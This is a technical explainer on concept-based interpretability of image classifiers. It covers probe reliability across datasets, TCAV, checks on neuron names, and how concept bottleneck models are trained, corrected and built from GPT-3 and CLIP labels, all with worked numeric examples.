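Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, kept a scene classifier fixed and changed only the labelled images used to explain it. They used ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images), two parts of Broden, the collection used in Network Dissection. One simple method predicts the classifier's answer from the human concept labels. It explained "hockey arena" by "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20k, but by "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. Network Dissection gave 60 of 123 units very different names with the two datasets, including one unit it called "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

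They also trained a concept activation vector for each of 32 concepts on each dataset. The probes worked well on both, with average AUCs of 92.0 and 88.1. AUC is the chance, here in per cent, that a probe scores a random image with the concept higher than a random image without it. Yet the two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine similarity of about 0.08, so they were almost at right angles.

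Two good probes can differ this much when several features occur together. If images with the concept have the activation (1, 1) and those without it have (0, 0), the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) both separate them perfectly, although the similarity between the two directions is 0. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the datasets determine which direction the probe finds. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20k's. Chance probably contributes too, because many directions fit a small set of images about equally well.

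They recommend using labelled images that resemble the model's training data. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) derives an upper bound on the error that a mismatch between the two can cause.

### Concepts that are harder to learn than the class

Explaining a model's prediction of "bathroom" by the concept "toilet" suggests that the model recognises the toilet and infers the room from it. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that this is doubtful if toilets are harder to recognise than bathrooms. They trained linear classifiers to detect the concepts from the activations of a ResNet-18 and measured their normalised average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks images with the concept above those without it, and which corrects for how common the concept is.

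The median score was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the 365 scene classes. On CUB, it was 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. For ten random scene classes, 36 of the 50 concepts that mattered most in the explanations (five per class) were harder to learn than their class. "Bathroom" scored 43.3%, while its concepts ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door".

The comparison favours the classes, because their scores come from a network trained to recognise them, whereas the concepts' scores come from only a linear classifier on a frozen network. Concepts that are hard to learn can also contribute to a class that is easy to learn, because weak cues can combine into a strong one. If five independent detectors are each right 70% of the time, their majority vote is right 84% of the time. But if a probe detects screen doors unreliably, its score is not a good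 reason to tell a user that the model saw one. Ramaswamy and colleagues advise using only concepts that are easier to learn than the class. After a separate study with people, they also advise using fewer than 32 concepts.

### Does the model use the direction?

To find out whether a model uses a direction, a researcher can change the activations and watch the output. Adding a concept means replacing the activation x by x + αv, where v is the direction with length 1 and α is the size of the step. Removing it means replacing x by

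x − (x · v)v

In the two-unit example from the previous section, the cardinal photograph had the activation x = (5, 3), the direction for "red breast" was v = (0.6, 0.8), and the cardinal logit was 9.5. Since x · v is 5.4, removing the direction from the activation leaves (1.76, −1.32), and the logit falls to −3.1.

This drop isn't yet evidence that the model relies on red breasts. Removing the direction (1, 0), which has no known meaning, also lowers the logit, to 4.5. The researcher has to compare the drop with the effect of removing many random directions and related concepts. Large changes also create activations that no photograph would cause. For example, units in many networks can't output negative numbers such as −1.32.

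TCAV avoids this last problem by taking tiny steps. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used it to test the direction for "dog" in ResNet-50 on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. Steps along the direction made dog breeds more likely on about 70% of images, while most other classes stayed near the 50% expected for an irrelevant concept. So the direction affected the right classes, which the probe's accuracy alone couldn't have shown. But in several late layers the dog breeds didn't stand out, even though concepts are usually easier to read there.

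Nicolson and colleagues found that a concept can seem to have opposite effects in different layers. In one of their networks, probes for shapes were more than 93% accurate in every layer, but "cross" seemed to make the class "solid red squares" more likely in one layer and less likely in the next. They prove that directions in two layers can have the same effect on every image only if the computation between the layers has a special form, which is unlikely in practice.

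One measure of how often layers disagree scores each pair of concept and class from 0, if the layers split evenly, to 1, if all layers are on the same side of the random baseline. The average was 0.84 for the artificial images and 0.87 for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. But 23% of the scores for the artificial images and 14% for the ResNet-50 were 0.5 or lower, meaning at least a quarter of the layers disagreed with the rest.

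Nicolson and colleagues also tested a network that detects melanoma, a type of skin cancer. Its TCAV scores looked sensible, because irregular structures in the skin made "malignant" more likely. But the probes for medical concepts were only 60–75% accurate, and the direction for "regular vascular structures" was more similar to that for "irregular vascular structures" than to any other. The researchers suspect this is because both probes used the same images as negative examples. They concluded that the scores for the medical concepts had no clear meaning, even though the scores matched what a doctor would expect.

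### Sanity checks for the names of units

The name of a single unit can also be wrong in ways that a high score hides. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng give the example of a unit that activates only for pets. The test images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo:

| Proposed name | Share of activating images that fit the name | Share of fitting images that activate the unit | IoU |
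|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Someone who sees only the images that activate the unit can't tell that "pet" is a better name for it than "animal". People who rated the names from Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect saw only such images.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng turned this example into two tests. One deletes half of the correct concept labels at random, which imitates a name that is too narrow, and the other adds an equal number of wrong ones, which imitates a name that is too broad. A good measure should give a lower score in both cases, but only five of 18 did so reliably: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (which ranks names in the same order as IoU) and the area under the precision–recall curve.

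Accuracy failed both tests, mainly because most concepts are rare. Suppose a concept appears in 10 of 10,000 images and a unit detects it perfectly. Deleting five of the ten labels lowers accuracy only from 100% to 99.95% but halves the IoU. Tests on generated pictures, including the one in which LINE scored 0.95, have a different weakness. If a unit responds to all cats, pictures of black cats will activate it, so the name "black cat" scores well even though it is too narrow.

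Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculated how many images a reliable name requires. For a list of K names and n random test images, the measured accuracy of every name is within

√(ln(2K/δ) / 2n)

of its true accuracy, with probability at least 1 − δ. With 10,000 images, 1,000 names and δ = 0.05, the margin is 0.023, and 20,000 names raise it only to 0.026. For AUC, the margin also depends on how common the concept is. With 1,000 names, it is 0.046 for a concept in half of the images but 0.73 for one in a thousand, which is too wide to be useful. The guarantee also requires test images from the population to which the name should apply, so it doesn't cover a switch from ADE20k to Pascal.

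Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, test each name after proposing it. For one unit in ResNet-18, both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat" seemed to fit the most activating images. The activation rate was 0.26 for the first name and 0.98 for the second. This casts doubt on the first name, but the second could still be too narrow if the unit also responds to other kinds of fur.

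### Which uses of a probe remain sound

A probe can be a useful detector even if the model doesn't use the probe's direction. If the probe reliably detects red breasts in new photographs from one source, it can be used to sort other photographs from that source. Using it on photographs from another source requires a new test, preferably with images in which the concept and the features that usually accompany it appear separately.

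If a linear probe has plenty of well-labelled examples and still does no better than its control, the concept probably isn't linearly readable in that layer, though the layer may encode it nonlinearly. Comparing layers or models is also reasonable if the images, probe type and controls stay the same.

Probes are a good way for an auditor to find features that a model may be wrongly relying on. In the melanoma network, probes for rulers and dark corners in the photographs were 80–90% accurate, so the network had information about features that have nothing to do with the disease. TCAV couldn't settle whether the network used the rulers, because the results at one layer suggested that rulers made "malignant" more likely and those at another suggested that they made it less likely. A more direct test would be to photograph the same patch of skin with and without a ruler and compare the network's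 outputs.

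## How does a concept bottleneck model work, and how is it corrected?

A concept bottleneck model classifies an image x in two steps. The concept predictor g turns the image into K concept scores, and the class predictor f turns those scores into the class f(g(x)). Koh and colleagues make such a model from an ordinary network by resizing one of its layers to K units and training each unit to match the human labels for one concept. Only the training images need concept labels.

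### Three ways to train the two halves

Training minimises a loss, a number that grows as the outputs get further from the labels. Let c be the human concept labels of an image, y its true class, L_C the loss on the concepts and L_Y the loss on the class. The sums below run over the training images.

- **Independent:** choose g to minimise Σ L_C(g(x), c), and separately choose f to minimise Σ L_Y(f(c), y).
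- **Sequential:** choose g in the same way, then choose f to minimise Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
- **Joint:** choose f and g together to minimise Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ L_C(g(x), c)].

In independent training, f learns from the human concept labels and isn't exposed to g's mistakes until the model is in use. In sequential training, f learns from the scores that g produces, so it can give "crest" less weight if g often misses crests. Joint training also adjusts g to improve the class prediction. The number λ sets how much the concept errors count. With λ close to 0, the result is an ordinary network, and with a very large λ, it is close to a sequential bottleneck. Joint training can therefore increase class accuracy by moving a score away from its concept, which is one source of leakage.

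A concept score can be hard, meaning 0 or 1, or soft. A soft score is either a probability p or the logit ℓ behind it, where p = 1/(1 + e^(−ℓ)). Probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999 look almost the same, but their logits are 4.6 and 6.9. Soft scores let f use the model's uncertainty. They can also carry other information, whereas four hard scores have only 16 possible combinations.

### Knee x-rays and birds

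Koh and colleagues tested the design on two tasks. The first was to grade the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee x-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The second was to identify 200 bird species in the CUB dataset, using 112 concepts. For the x-rays, they measured the root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error.

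| Model | Grade error (RMSE) | Species error | Concept error, x-rays (RMSE) | Concept error, birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 0.529 | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 0.527 | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 0.543 | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 0.680 (linear probe) | 9.3% (linear probe) |

On the x-rays, the bottleneck did not reduce accuracy, and the sequential model needed about a quarter of the training data to match the ordinary network. This task suits the method unusually well, because radiologists use the same ten concepts to assign the grade. On the birds, the bottleneck lowered accuracy by 2.4 percentage points with joint training and by more than six with the other two methods. The low concept error on the birds is weaker evidence than it looks, because CUB gives every bird of a species the same concept labels, whereas radiologists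 labelled each x-ray individually.

Koh and colleagues worked out a simple case in which a bottleneck helps. Everything is linear, the input has D numbers, and the concept labels and the target have random noise with variances σ_C² and σ_Y². With very many training examples, the excess error of an independent bottleneck (its error beyond what noise makes unavoidable), divided by that of an ordinary model, is at most

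((K/D) σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

If D = 1,000, σ_Y² = 9 and σ_C² = 1, the ratio is at most 0.11 for 10 concepts and 0.55 for 500, so in this setting the guaranteed advantage shrinks as the vocabulary grows. Real networks aren't linear, but the formula fits the contrast between ten carefully labelled x-ray concepts and 112 noisy bird concepts.

### Correcting one score

Suppose a bottleneck with five concepts looks at the photograph of the cardinal and has to choose between a cardinal, a scarlet tanager (a red bird with black wings and no crest) and a goldfinch. The numbers are invented:

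| Concept | Score | Weight for cardinal | Weight for tanager | Weight for goldfinch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red breast | 0.9 | 2 | 2 | −2 |
| yellow breast | 0.1 | −2 | −2 | 3 |
| crest | 0.2 | 3 | −2 | −2 |
| cone-shaped beak | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| black wings | 0.5 | −2 | 3 | 2 |
| **Weighted sum** | | **1.8** | **2.7** | **−0.3** |

The model predicts "scarlet tanager". A person sees the crest and raises its score from 0.2 to 1. This adds 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 to the cardinal's sum and subtracts 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 from each of the other two. The new sums are 4.2, 1.1 and −1.9, so the model now predicts "cardinal".

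An accurate correction doesn't always change the model's answer. Raising "cone-shaped beak" from 0.6 to 1 increases the cardinal's score only to 2.2, still below the tanager's 2.7.

Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by copying in the labels from the dataset. On the x-rays, correcting two concepts lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Without corrections, the independent model was slightly worse than the others, but it was the best once all ten concepts were correct. That makes sense because its class predictor had learned from human labels, which are what corrections supply.

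Good accuracy before correction doesn't guarantee that corrections will work. When Koh and colleagues set λ to 0.01 on the x-rays, the scores matched the concepts less well, and correcting them slightly increased the error. Corrections helped less with a linear class predictor than with a small neural network, although the models were about equally accurate beforehand, and Koh and colleagues couldn't explain the difference.

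Corrections are less straightforward on the bird data, because the class predictors of the sequential and joint models take logits, and no particular logit value corresponds to "yes" or "no". Koh and colleagues set a corrected concept to the 95th percentile of its logits in the training data for "yes" and the 5th percentile for "no". They also trained a joint model that passes on probabilities instead. It had a higher species error than the logit version (22.4%, compared with 19.9%) but responded better to corrections.

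Koh and colleagues corrected related concepts together, such as all the wing colours, and only when the part was visible. Accuracy rose substantially once several groups had been corrected. But the "correct" values were the species-level labels, so every correction also gave the model information about the species. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that these results are optimistic.

### Which score to correct first

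The x-ray experiment corrected concepts in one fixed order for all patients, chosen on separate validation images. The bird experiment used a random order, so many corrections were probably irrelevant to the photograph. *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models* (2022) compares several intervention methods on independent and joint models and reports similar findings for both.

Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, choose the concepts whose correction is most likely to change the answer. For a single concept with probability p, they compute the class once with the concept set to 1 and once with it set to 0. The concept's responsiveness is

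p × [1 if "yes" changes the class, otherwise 0] + (1 − p) × [1 if "no" changes the class, otherwise 0]

In the example above, "black wings" has a score of 0.5. Setting it to 0 changes the answer to "cardinal" and setting it to 1 doesn't, so its responsiveness is 0.5. For "crest", only setting it to 1 changes the answer, so its responsiveness is 0.2. The two breast colours have a responsiveness of 0.1 each, and the beak has 0. The person would therefore check the wings first, see that they aren't black, and arrive at the right species.

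Because this rule relies on the model's own probabilities, confident mistakes are the least likely to come up for correction, though they need it most. If the model had wrongly given "crest" a score of 0.02, the responsiveness would be only 0.02, and the person would probably never look at the crest.

### Letting more information through

A bottleneck can't be accurate if its concepts don't determine the class. In *Concept Embedding Models*, Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022) built a task with six concepts and 256 classes from photographs of celebrities. Six yes-or-no scores have only 64 combinations, so a bottleneck that uses them can predict at most 64 of the classes.

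One remedy is a side channel, which passes information from the image to the class predictor outside the concept scores. It can be as simple as a few extra units without names. Sinha and Zhang describe a second reason to add one, which is that the concept scores then don't have to carry the extra information. Koh and colleagues had already warned that the side channel may hold information about the concept a person is correcting, so the correction no longer changes everything the model uses about that concept.

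Concept embedding models are a more elaborate design. They compute two vectors from the image for every concept, v⁺ for "present" and v⁻ for "absent", along with a probability p that the concept is present. The class predictor receives the mixture

p v⁺ + (1 − p) v⁻

Suppose "crest" has v⁺ = (2, 1), v⁻ = (0, −1) and p = 0.2. The mixture is (0.4, −0.6). A person who corrects the concept sets p to 1, and the class predictor then receives (2, 1). During training, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues randomly correct each concept with probability 0.25 so that the model learns to respond to corrections.

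These models were at least as accurate as ordinary networks. On the celebrity task they beat a network without concepts by five percentage points, and on one artificial task they beat standard bottlenecks by up to 45 points. Correcting their concepts also had a strong effect. Models with extra unnamed units were accurate too, but correcting their concepts had little effect.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that concept embedding models remain interpretable because all information flows through vectors that belong to concepts. But training only requires that p can be calculated from the two vectors, so most of their content is unconstrained. A blue jay also has a crest, and its v⁺ might be (1, 3). The class predictor could then tell the two birds apart using only the vectors for "crest", although a person would see the same label and probability for both.

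Their results suggest that this happens. The vectors for "has white wings" clustered by species. In another test, they trained a model on 28 of CUB's concepts and used its vectors to predict the other 84. Its accuracy was 94.3%, compared with 91.8% for a model with unnamed units. They take the higher accuracy as a sign of interpretability, but vectors that identify the species would do just as well, because CUB's labels depend only on the species.

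The models also performed well when a few corrections were wrong. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues suggest that this is because even the vector for the wrong answer carries information about the class. This is useful when experts make mistakes, but it also makes decisions harder to check, because the model can reach the right class for reasons that don't appear in the concept scores.

### Measuring reliance on the side channel

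Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a model depends on this extra information. They run it once normally and once in "bottleneck mode", in which the side channel no longer depends on the image. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is

SIS = (images for which both runs give the same class) / (all images)

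A score of 0.6 means that the side channel changes the answer for 40% of the images. With 1,000 test images, the bound that Debot and Marra use gives a margin of about 4.3 percentage points at 95% confidence. They report 2 points, which is too narrow.

They also add a penalty to the training loss for differences between the two runs. Its weight lets the developer choose how much accuracy to give up for independence from the side channel. The drop in accuracy can be very small. In one comparison, a linear model that judged whether a celebrity looks young was 84.94% accurate without the penalty and 84.75% accurate with it. The penalty also shifted the model's large weights to concepts such as grey hair, whereas many of the largest had belonged to unnamed units. It made models respond more to corrections as well.

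Models that Debot and Marra trained only for accuracy had low scores even when a side channel was unnecessary. In a task of adding two handwritten digits, the concepts are the digits, which completely determine the sum, so expressive models could have solved the task from the concepts alone. Without the penalty, they still used the side channel.

Linear class predictors may need one for a different reason. Suppose a class contains the images with exactly one of two concepts. With weights w₁ and w₂ and a constant b, a linear rule would need

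w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, but b < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b < 0

Adding the first pair of inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0 and adding the second gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0, so no such weights exist. The model can avoid this problem if the side channel supplies one unit for "the first concept without the second" and another for the reverse. A simple, readable final layer can therefore make a model more dependent on units that nobody can interpret. On the digit task, linear models were either accurate and completely dependent on the side channel, or independent of it and very inaccurate.

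A high SIS doesn't show that the concept scores are sound, because a standard bottleneck without a side channel has an SIS of 1 by definition, however much leakage its concept scores contain. Debot and Marra assume that the developer has dealt with leakage separately.

### Corrections on unfamiliar images

Bottlenecks can be more robust than ordinary networks when test images differ from training images. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network's error rate in identifying species was 62.7%, compared with between 48% and 50% for the bottlenecks. Several species share each concept, so a concept appears with several backgrounds in training and the model is less likely to associate it with any one of them.

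In a standard bottleneck, corrections help with the remaining errors. The corrected value "crest: yes" is the same number for a sharp photograph and a blurred one, so each correction makes the class predictor's input more like its training inputs. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) reports that accuracy on familiar and unfamiliar images converges to the same point as the number of corrections increases.

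In a concept embedding model, correcting "crest" selects v⁺, but the model still computes v⁺ from the image. If a blurred photograph produces (−3, 6) instead of something like (2, 1), the class predictor receives (−3, 6) even after a perfect correction. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* calls this problem leakage poisoning. It describes a trade-off, because the extra information v⁺ carries from the image also compensates for missing concepts on familiar images. Concept scores are noticeably more uncertain on unfamiliar images, which could serve as a warning.

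### Robots with a known rule

With real photographs, it is hard to tell whether a correction failed because of the model, the labels or a missing concept. Skirzyński and colleagues therefore created pictures of two types of robot, Glorps and Drents, and defined the rule that separates them. A robot's score starts at −16.5. A closed mouth, a round body, a round head, antennae and triangular ears add 6 each, and pointy feet add 8. Knees subtract 3 and elbows subtract 2. A robot with a total score of s is a Glorp with probability 1/(1 + e^(−4.2s)).

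A robot with a closed mouth, a round body and a round head but none of the other features has s = 1.5 and is almost certainly a Glorp. If it also has elbows, s is −0.5 and the probability that it is a Glorp drops to 11%. Skirzyński and colleagues left elbows out of every vocabulary. Under their rule, a model without information about elbows can classify at most about 93% of robots correctly, even if it has all the other information.

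The better of two vocabularies contained the rule's seven other concepts. The second imitated what people might list after seeing only the training images. It replaced "pointy feet" with the six foot shapes in those images, for a total of 12 concepts, but the test images contained ten foot shapes. Corrections came from the true labels, from a simulated expert that was right 80% of the time on each concept, or from a language model that was given the picture. The table gives the standard bottleneck's accuracy. An ordinary network reached 88%.

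| Vocabulary | Source of corrections | None | Up to 1 | Up to 3 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 concepts from the rule | true labels | 84.5% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 92.0% |
| | expert | 84.5% | 88.6% | 86.6% | 86.0% |
| | language model | 84.5% | 83.9% | 83.5% | 83.6% |
| 12 concepts, foot shapes missing | true labels | 77.6% | 83.5% | 84.5% | 85.7% |
| | expert | 77.6% | 81.8% | 81.8% | 80.5% |
| | language model | 77.6% | 80.5% | 80.7% | 80.3% |

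With the rule's own concepts, one perfect correction was almost as good as correcting everything. When the expert made the corrections, one was better than many. A likely reason is that an expert who is wrong on one concept in five makes on average 1.4 mistakes per robot when correcting all seven, and some of those mistakes overwrite scores that were right.

The language model was also right about 80% of the time on average, yet it was far less useful than the expert. Its mistakes were mostly about knees, where it was right only half the time. The bottleneck couldn't detect knees either, so that concept needed correcting most often. When Skirzyński and colleagues swapped only the expert's and the language model's answers about knees, the language model's result with one correction rose from 83.9% to 88.5%, and the expert's fell from 88.6% to 84.0%.

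A constraint that looks sensible can also make corrections much less useful. For example, a developer might forbid the model to treat knees as evidence against "Glorp", since both types have them. This constraint lowered training accuracy only from 93.0% to 91.5%, and it raised test accuracy before corrections because the model stopped using an unreliable score. But correcting every concept then raised accuracy by only one or two points, compared with about eight without the constraint.

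### When a concept is missing

The 12-concept vocabulary didn't include the foot shapes of 40% of the test robots. All six foot concepts are false for such a robot, so correcting them can't give the model any information about whether its feet are pointy. Even with every concept corrected, the standard bottleneck was right on only 77% of these robots, compared with 92% of the others.

Models that pass on more than the listed concepts could have made up for this. Skirzyński and colleagues tested three such designs, and none of them did better than the ordinary network, even with perfect corrections. The causes were different:

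- **Concept embedding models** had the information but barely used it. A probe trained on the vectors of robots with new foot shapes could tell pointy from flat feet with 99% accuracy. A probe trained on familiar foot shapes was only 30–90% accurate on the new ones. The class predictor had also learned only from familiar feet, so it had the same difficulty.
- **Probabilistic bottlenecks**, which represent each concept by a probability distribution, lost information when someone corrected them. A correction replaces what the model computed from the image with a fixed vector for "present" or "absent". For a concept that the model can't detect, such as knees, these two vectors were almost identical, so the correction removed detail and added very little.
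- **Energy-based bottlenecks**, which learn the concepts and the class from one shared representation of the image, suffered from the incomplete concepts during training. Without the concept part of the loss, they were eight points more accurate before any correction.

### Small errors in many concepts

For a task with more concepts, Skirzyński and colleagues used pictures of completed Sudoku puzzles. A board is valid if all nine rows, nine columns and nine blocks are correct, which gives 27 concepts. Each model had to select the boards it could classify with 99% accuracy and leave the rest to a person. On sharp images, the standard bottleneck handled 80% of boards without help, while an ordinary network handled under 3%. The bottleneck's advantage probably comes from learning the 27 checks separately from the rule that combines them.

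On blurred images, average concept accuracy fell only from 97.5% to 92.3%, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from 25% to 59%. If errors were independent, those shares would be about 50% and 89%, so the mistakes must cluster on certain boards. The share of boards that the bottleneck handled without help dropped to 59%.

Asking a person to verify more concepts didn't always save more work. In the sharp images, after subtracting the effort of the checks, the standard bottleneck saved 82% of the work with up to three checks per deferred board but only 75% with no limit. This measure assumes every check takes the same effort and doesn't measure how well real people would do the checks.

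### Corrections when software supplies the labels

All the gains so far depend on concept labels that are mostly right. Skirzyński and colleagues also trained bottlenecks for the robots with labels from CLIP. Correcting these models with the true concept values made them worse. The standard design fell from 71.9% to 60.8% when one concept was corrected and to 53.6% when all were.

To find the reason, they replaced each model's exact scores with the same scores rounded to yes or no. This changes none of the model's answers, but accuracy on the affected robots still fell by 11.3 points, compared with 14.7 when they used the true values. They conclude that the class predictor had been relying on leakage in the exact scores. But rounding also removes legitimate differences of degree and gives the class predictor more extreme inputs than it usually receives, so leakage may not account for the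 whole drop.

The pattern also appeared in a single training run on photographs of 25 species from CUB. With human labels for each image, correcting all 312 concepts raised accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6%, whereas with labels from CLIP, the same correction lowered it from 84.8% to 44.5%.

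## How are thousands of concepts supplied without hand labelling?

Labelling every image for every concept takes one judgement for each image-concept pair. For CUB, with 11,788 photographs and 312 attributes, that is about 3.7 million judgements. The numbers of images and concepts both tend to grow with the number of classes, so doubling the classes can quadruple the work. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) built what they believe is the first concept bottleneck for ImageNet, with 4,505 concepts. Labelling ImageNet's more than one million training images by hand for those concepts would have required over 4.5 billion judgements, or more than 3,000 years of full-time work for one person at five seconds per judgement.

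Labelling each species once, instead of each photograph, would reduce the work for CUB to 22,400 judgements (200 species × 112 concepts), but it would mislabel some birds, such as brown females of a species whose label says "red breast". Most researchers therefore use other models to propose the concept names, to judge which images they fit, or both. A concept label that comes from a model instead of a human annotator is called a surrogate label. The main pipelines date from 2022 to 2024, and their accuracies reflect the backbones of the time.

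### Directions from other datasets or from text

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022), in *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, start with a finished network and leave its training images unlabelled. They compute a concept activation vector for each concept, as in TCAV, from 50 pairs of images that usually come from a different dataset. A vocabulary of 170 concepts then needs about 17,000 labelled examples, however large the training set is. If x is an image's activation and v the concept's vector, the concept score is

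(x · v) / (v · v)

A linear classifier turns these scores into a class. Its training minimises the usual classification loss plus a penalty on the weights w,

λ [α Σ|w| + (1 − α) Σw²] / (number of concepts × number of classes)

Penalizing the sum of the weights' absolute values pushes many weights to exactly zero, which leaves fewer concepts to read for each class. Penalizing the sum of their squares keeps the remaining weights small. Several later pipelines use this combination, called the elastic net.

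If the backbone is CLIP, the concept vectors don't require any images. CLIP's text encoder turns a word such as "stripes" into a vector, which the method uses as the concept vector v. The concept names come from ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts, which lists whiskers, four legs and sharp claws for "cat". On CIFAR-100, the original model was 70.1% accurate, while the bottleneck reached 52.0% with 170 concepts from Broden and 60.0% with 527 from ConceptNet.

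Yuksekgonul and colleagues also offer a version with a residual, a second linear classifier that bypasses the concepts and takes the whole activation vector as input. They train it last, with the bottleneck fixed. It raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 60.0% to 69.1%, so it must have changed the answer on at least 9% of the images.

A bottleneck for skin cancer with only eight medical concepts had an AUC of 94.7, compared with 96.3 for the original network. On a second collection of skin images, the bottleneck scored 73.6 and the original 82.1. This second gap is too large to count as a match, although Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe both results as matching the original.

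Each source of concept names or vectors has its own errors. A direction learned from one dataset may follow a different feature in another, as Ramaswamy and colleagues found with ADE20k and Pascal. CLIP's text vectors don't require a separate concept dataset, but they are unreliable for specialised terms such as "blue whitish veils", a sign of melanoma. ConceptNet lacks many classes. When Oikarinen and colleagues used its concept names for CUB, accuracy was 2.2% because ConceptNet has nothing useful on species such as the groove-billed ani.

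### Label-free bottlenecks: names from GPT-3, scores from CLIP

Oikarinen and colleagues get their concept names by asking GPT-3, an early large language model, for the most important features of each class, the things people commonly see around it, and the broader categories it belongs to. For "goldfish", the features include orange fins and a long, flowing tail. The second question is meant to bring in surroundings, so they leave it out for birds.

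Five filters then shorten the list. One run on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of small pictures, went as follows:

| What the filter removes | Example | Concepts left |
|---|---|---|
| (start) | | 177 |
| phrases of more than 30 characters | "white spots on the fur (in some cases)" | 174 |
| phrases too similar to a class name | "a car" | 164 |
| phrases too similar to another concept | "4 wheels" | 154 |
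| phrases whose five highest CLIP scores are low | "legs" | 147 |
| phrases that the new layer can't reproduce well | "a wheel" | 142 |

The last two examples show a weakness of the filters, which remove concepts that CLIP or the backbone fails to detect, even if the pictures contain them. Legs and wheels certainly appear in CIFAR-10, which has many pictures of horses and cars.

The next step adds a layer with one unit per concept, each a weighted sum of the backbone's activations. Training adjusts the weights until each unit's activations across the training images resemble CLIP's scores for its phrase. The backbone itself can be any network. Let q be the list of a unit's activations and p the list of CLIP's scores, both rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The loss is

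−Σ cos(q³, p³)

where the sum runs over the concepts, the cube applies to each number in a list, and cos is the cosine similarity.

Cubing gives most of the influence to images with extreme scores. Suppose CLIP's scores for four images are proportional to (3, 1, −1, −3). A first unit's activations are proportional to (3, −1, 1, −3), with the middle two values swapped, and a second unit's to (1, 3, −1, −3), with the top two swapped. Both units have an ordinary cosine similarity of 0.8 with CLIP's scores. After cubing, the first unit's similarity is 0.997 and the second's is 0.54. The last filter requires 0.45, so both units would keep their names.

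Finally, an elastic net fits a linear classifier with 25 to 35 non-zero weights per class. Once the activations are on disk, learning the model takes under four hours on one graphics processor. The table compares it with the original networks:

| Dataset | Concepts | Bottleneck | Original network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 128 | 86.4% | 88.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 824 | 65.1% | 70.1% |
| CUB | 211 | 74.3% | 76.7% |
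| Places365 (kinds of scene) | 2,202 | 43.7% | 48.6% |
| ImageNet | 4,505 | 72.0% | 76.1% |

The CIFAR-10 model has 128 concepts here and 142 above, probably because GPT-3 produces a different list on each run.

Accuracy is a poor indicator of a bad vocabulary. On CIFAR-10, a model with an unfiltered vocabulary was slightly more accurate than one whose vocabulary had been through all five filters (86.6% and 86.3%). But the unfiltered model's three largest weights for "automobile" were on "cars", "car" and "a car", which explain nothing because they repeat the class, and "bed" also had a small positive weight.

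### LaBo: fifty phrases for every class

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues (2022), in *Language in a Bottle*, use a much larger vocabulary. Their method, LaBo, collects 500 sentences about each class from GPT-3. A second language model splits these into shorter phrases, and a text search deletes the class name from them. LaBo keeps 50 phrases per class, or 10,000 for CUB.

It chooses phrases that separate the classes and that differ from one another. For the first goal, it averages CLIP's score for a phrase over the images of each class and divides by the total, so that each class y has a share s(y) of the phrase. The phrase's discriminability is

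D = Σ s(y) log s(y)

With three classes, shares of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give −0.64, and equal shares give −1.10, so the formula favours phrases that belong mainly to one class. For the second goal, LaBo takes each candidate's similarity to the closest chosen phrase and adds these up. The total value of a set of chosen phrases is

α Σ D(chosen phrases) + β Σ (each candidate's similarity to the closest chosen phrase)

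Suppose the candidates for the cardinal are "red breast", "bright red chest" and "thick beak". The first two have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.3 to the third. Choosing "red breast" gives a second sum of 1 + 0.9 + 0.3 = 2.2. Adding "bright red chest" raises it only to 2.3, whereas adding "thick beak" raises it to 2.9. A phrase adds less when the set already contains a similar one, and functions with such diminishing returns are called submodular. For these functions, picking the phrase that raises the total most at each step gives a result within a constant factor of the best possible.

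LaBo scores each phrase by the dot product of CLIP's vectors for the image and the phrase, so it has no concept layer to train and must use CLIP as the backbone. The final linear classifier is trained with the ordinary classification loss and has only positive weights. The weight between a phrase and a class starts larger if GPT-3 wrote the phrase for that class.

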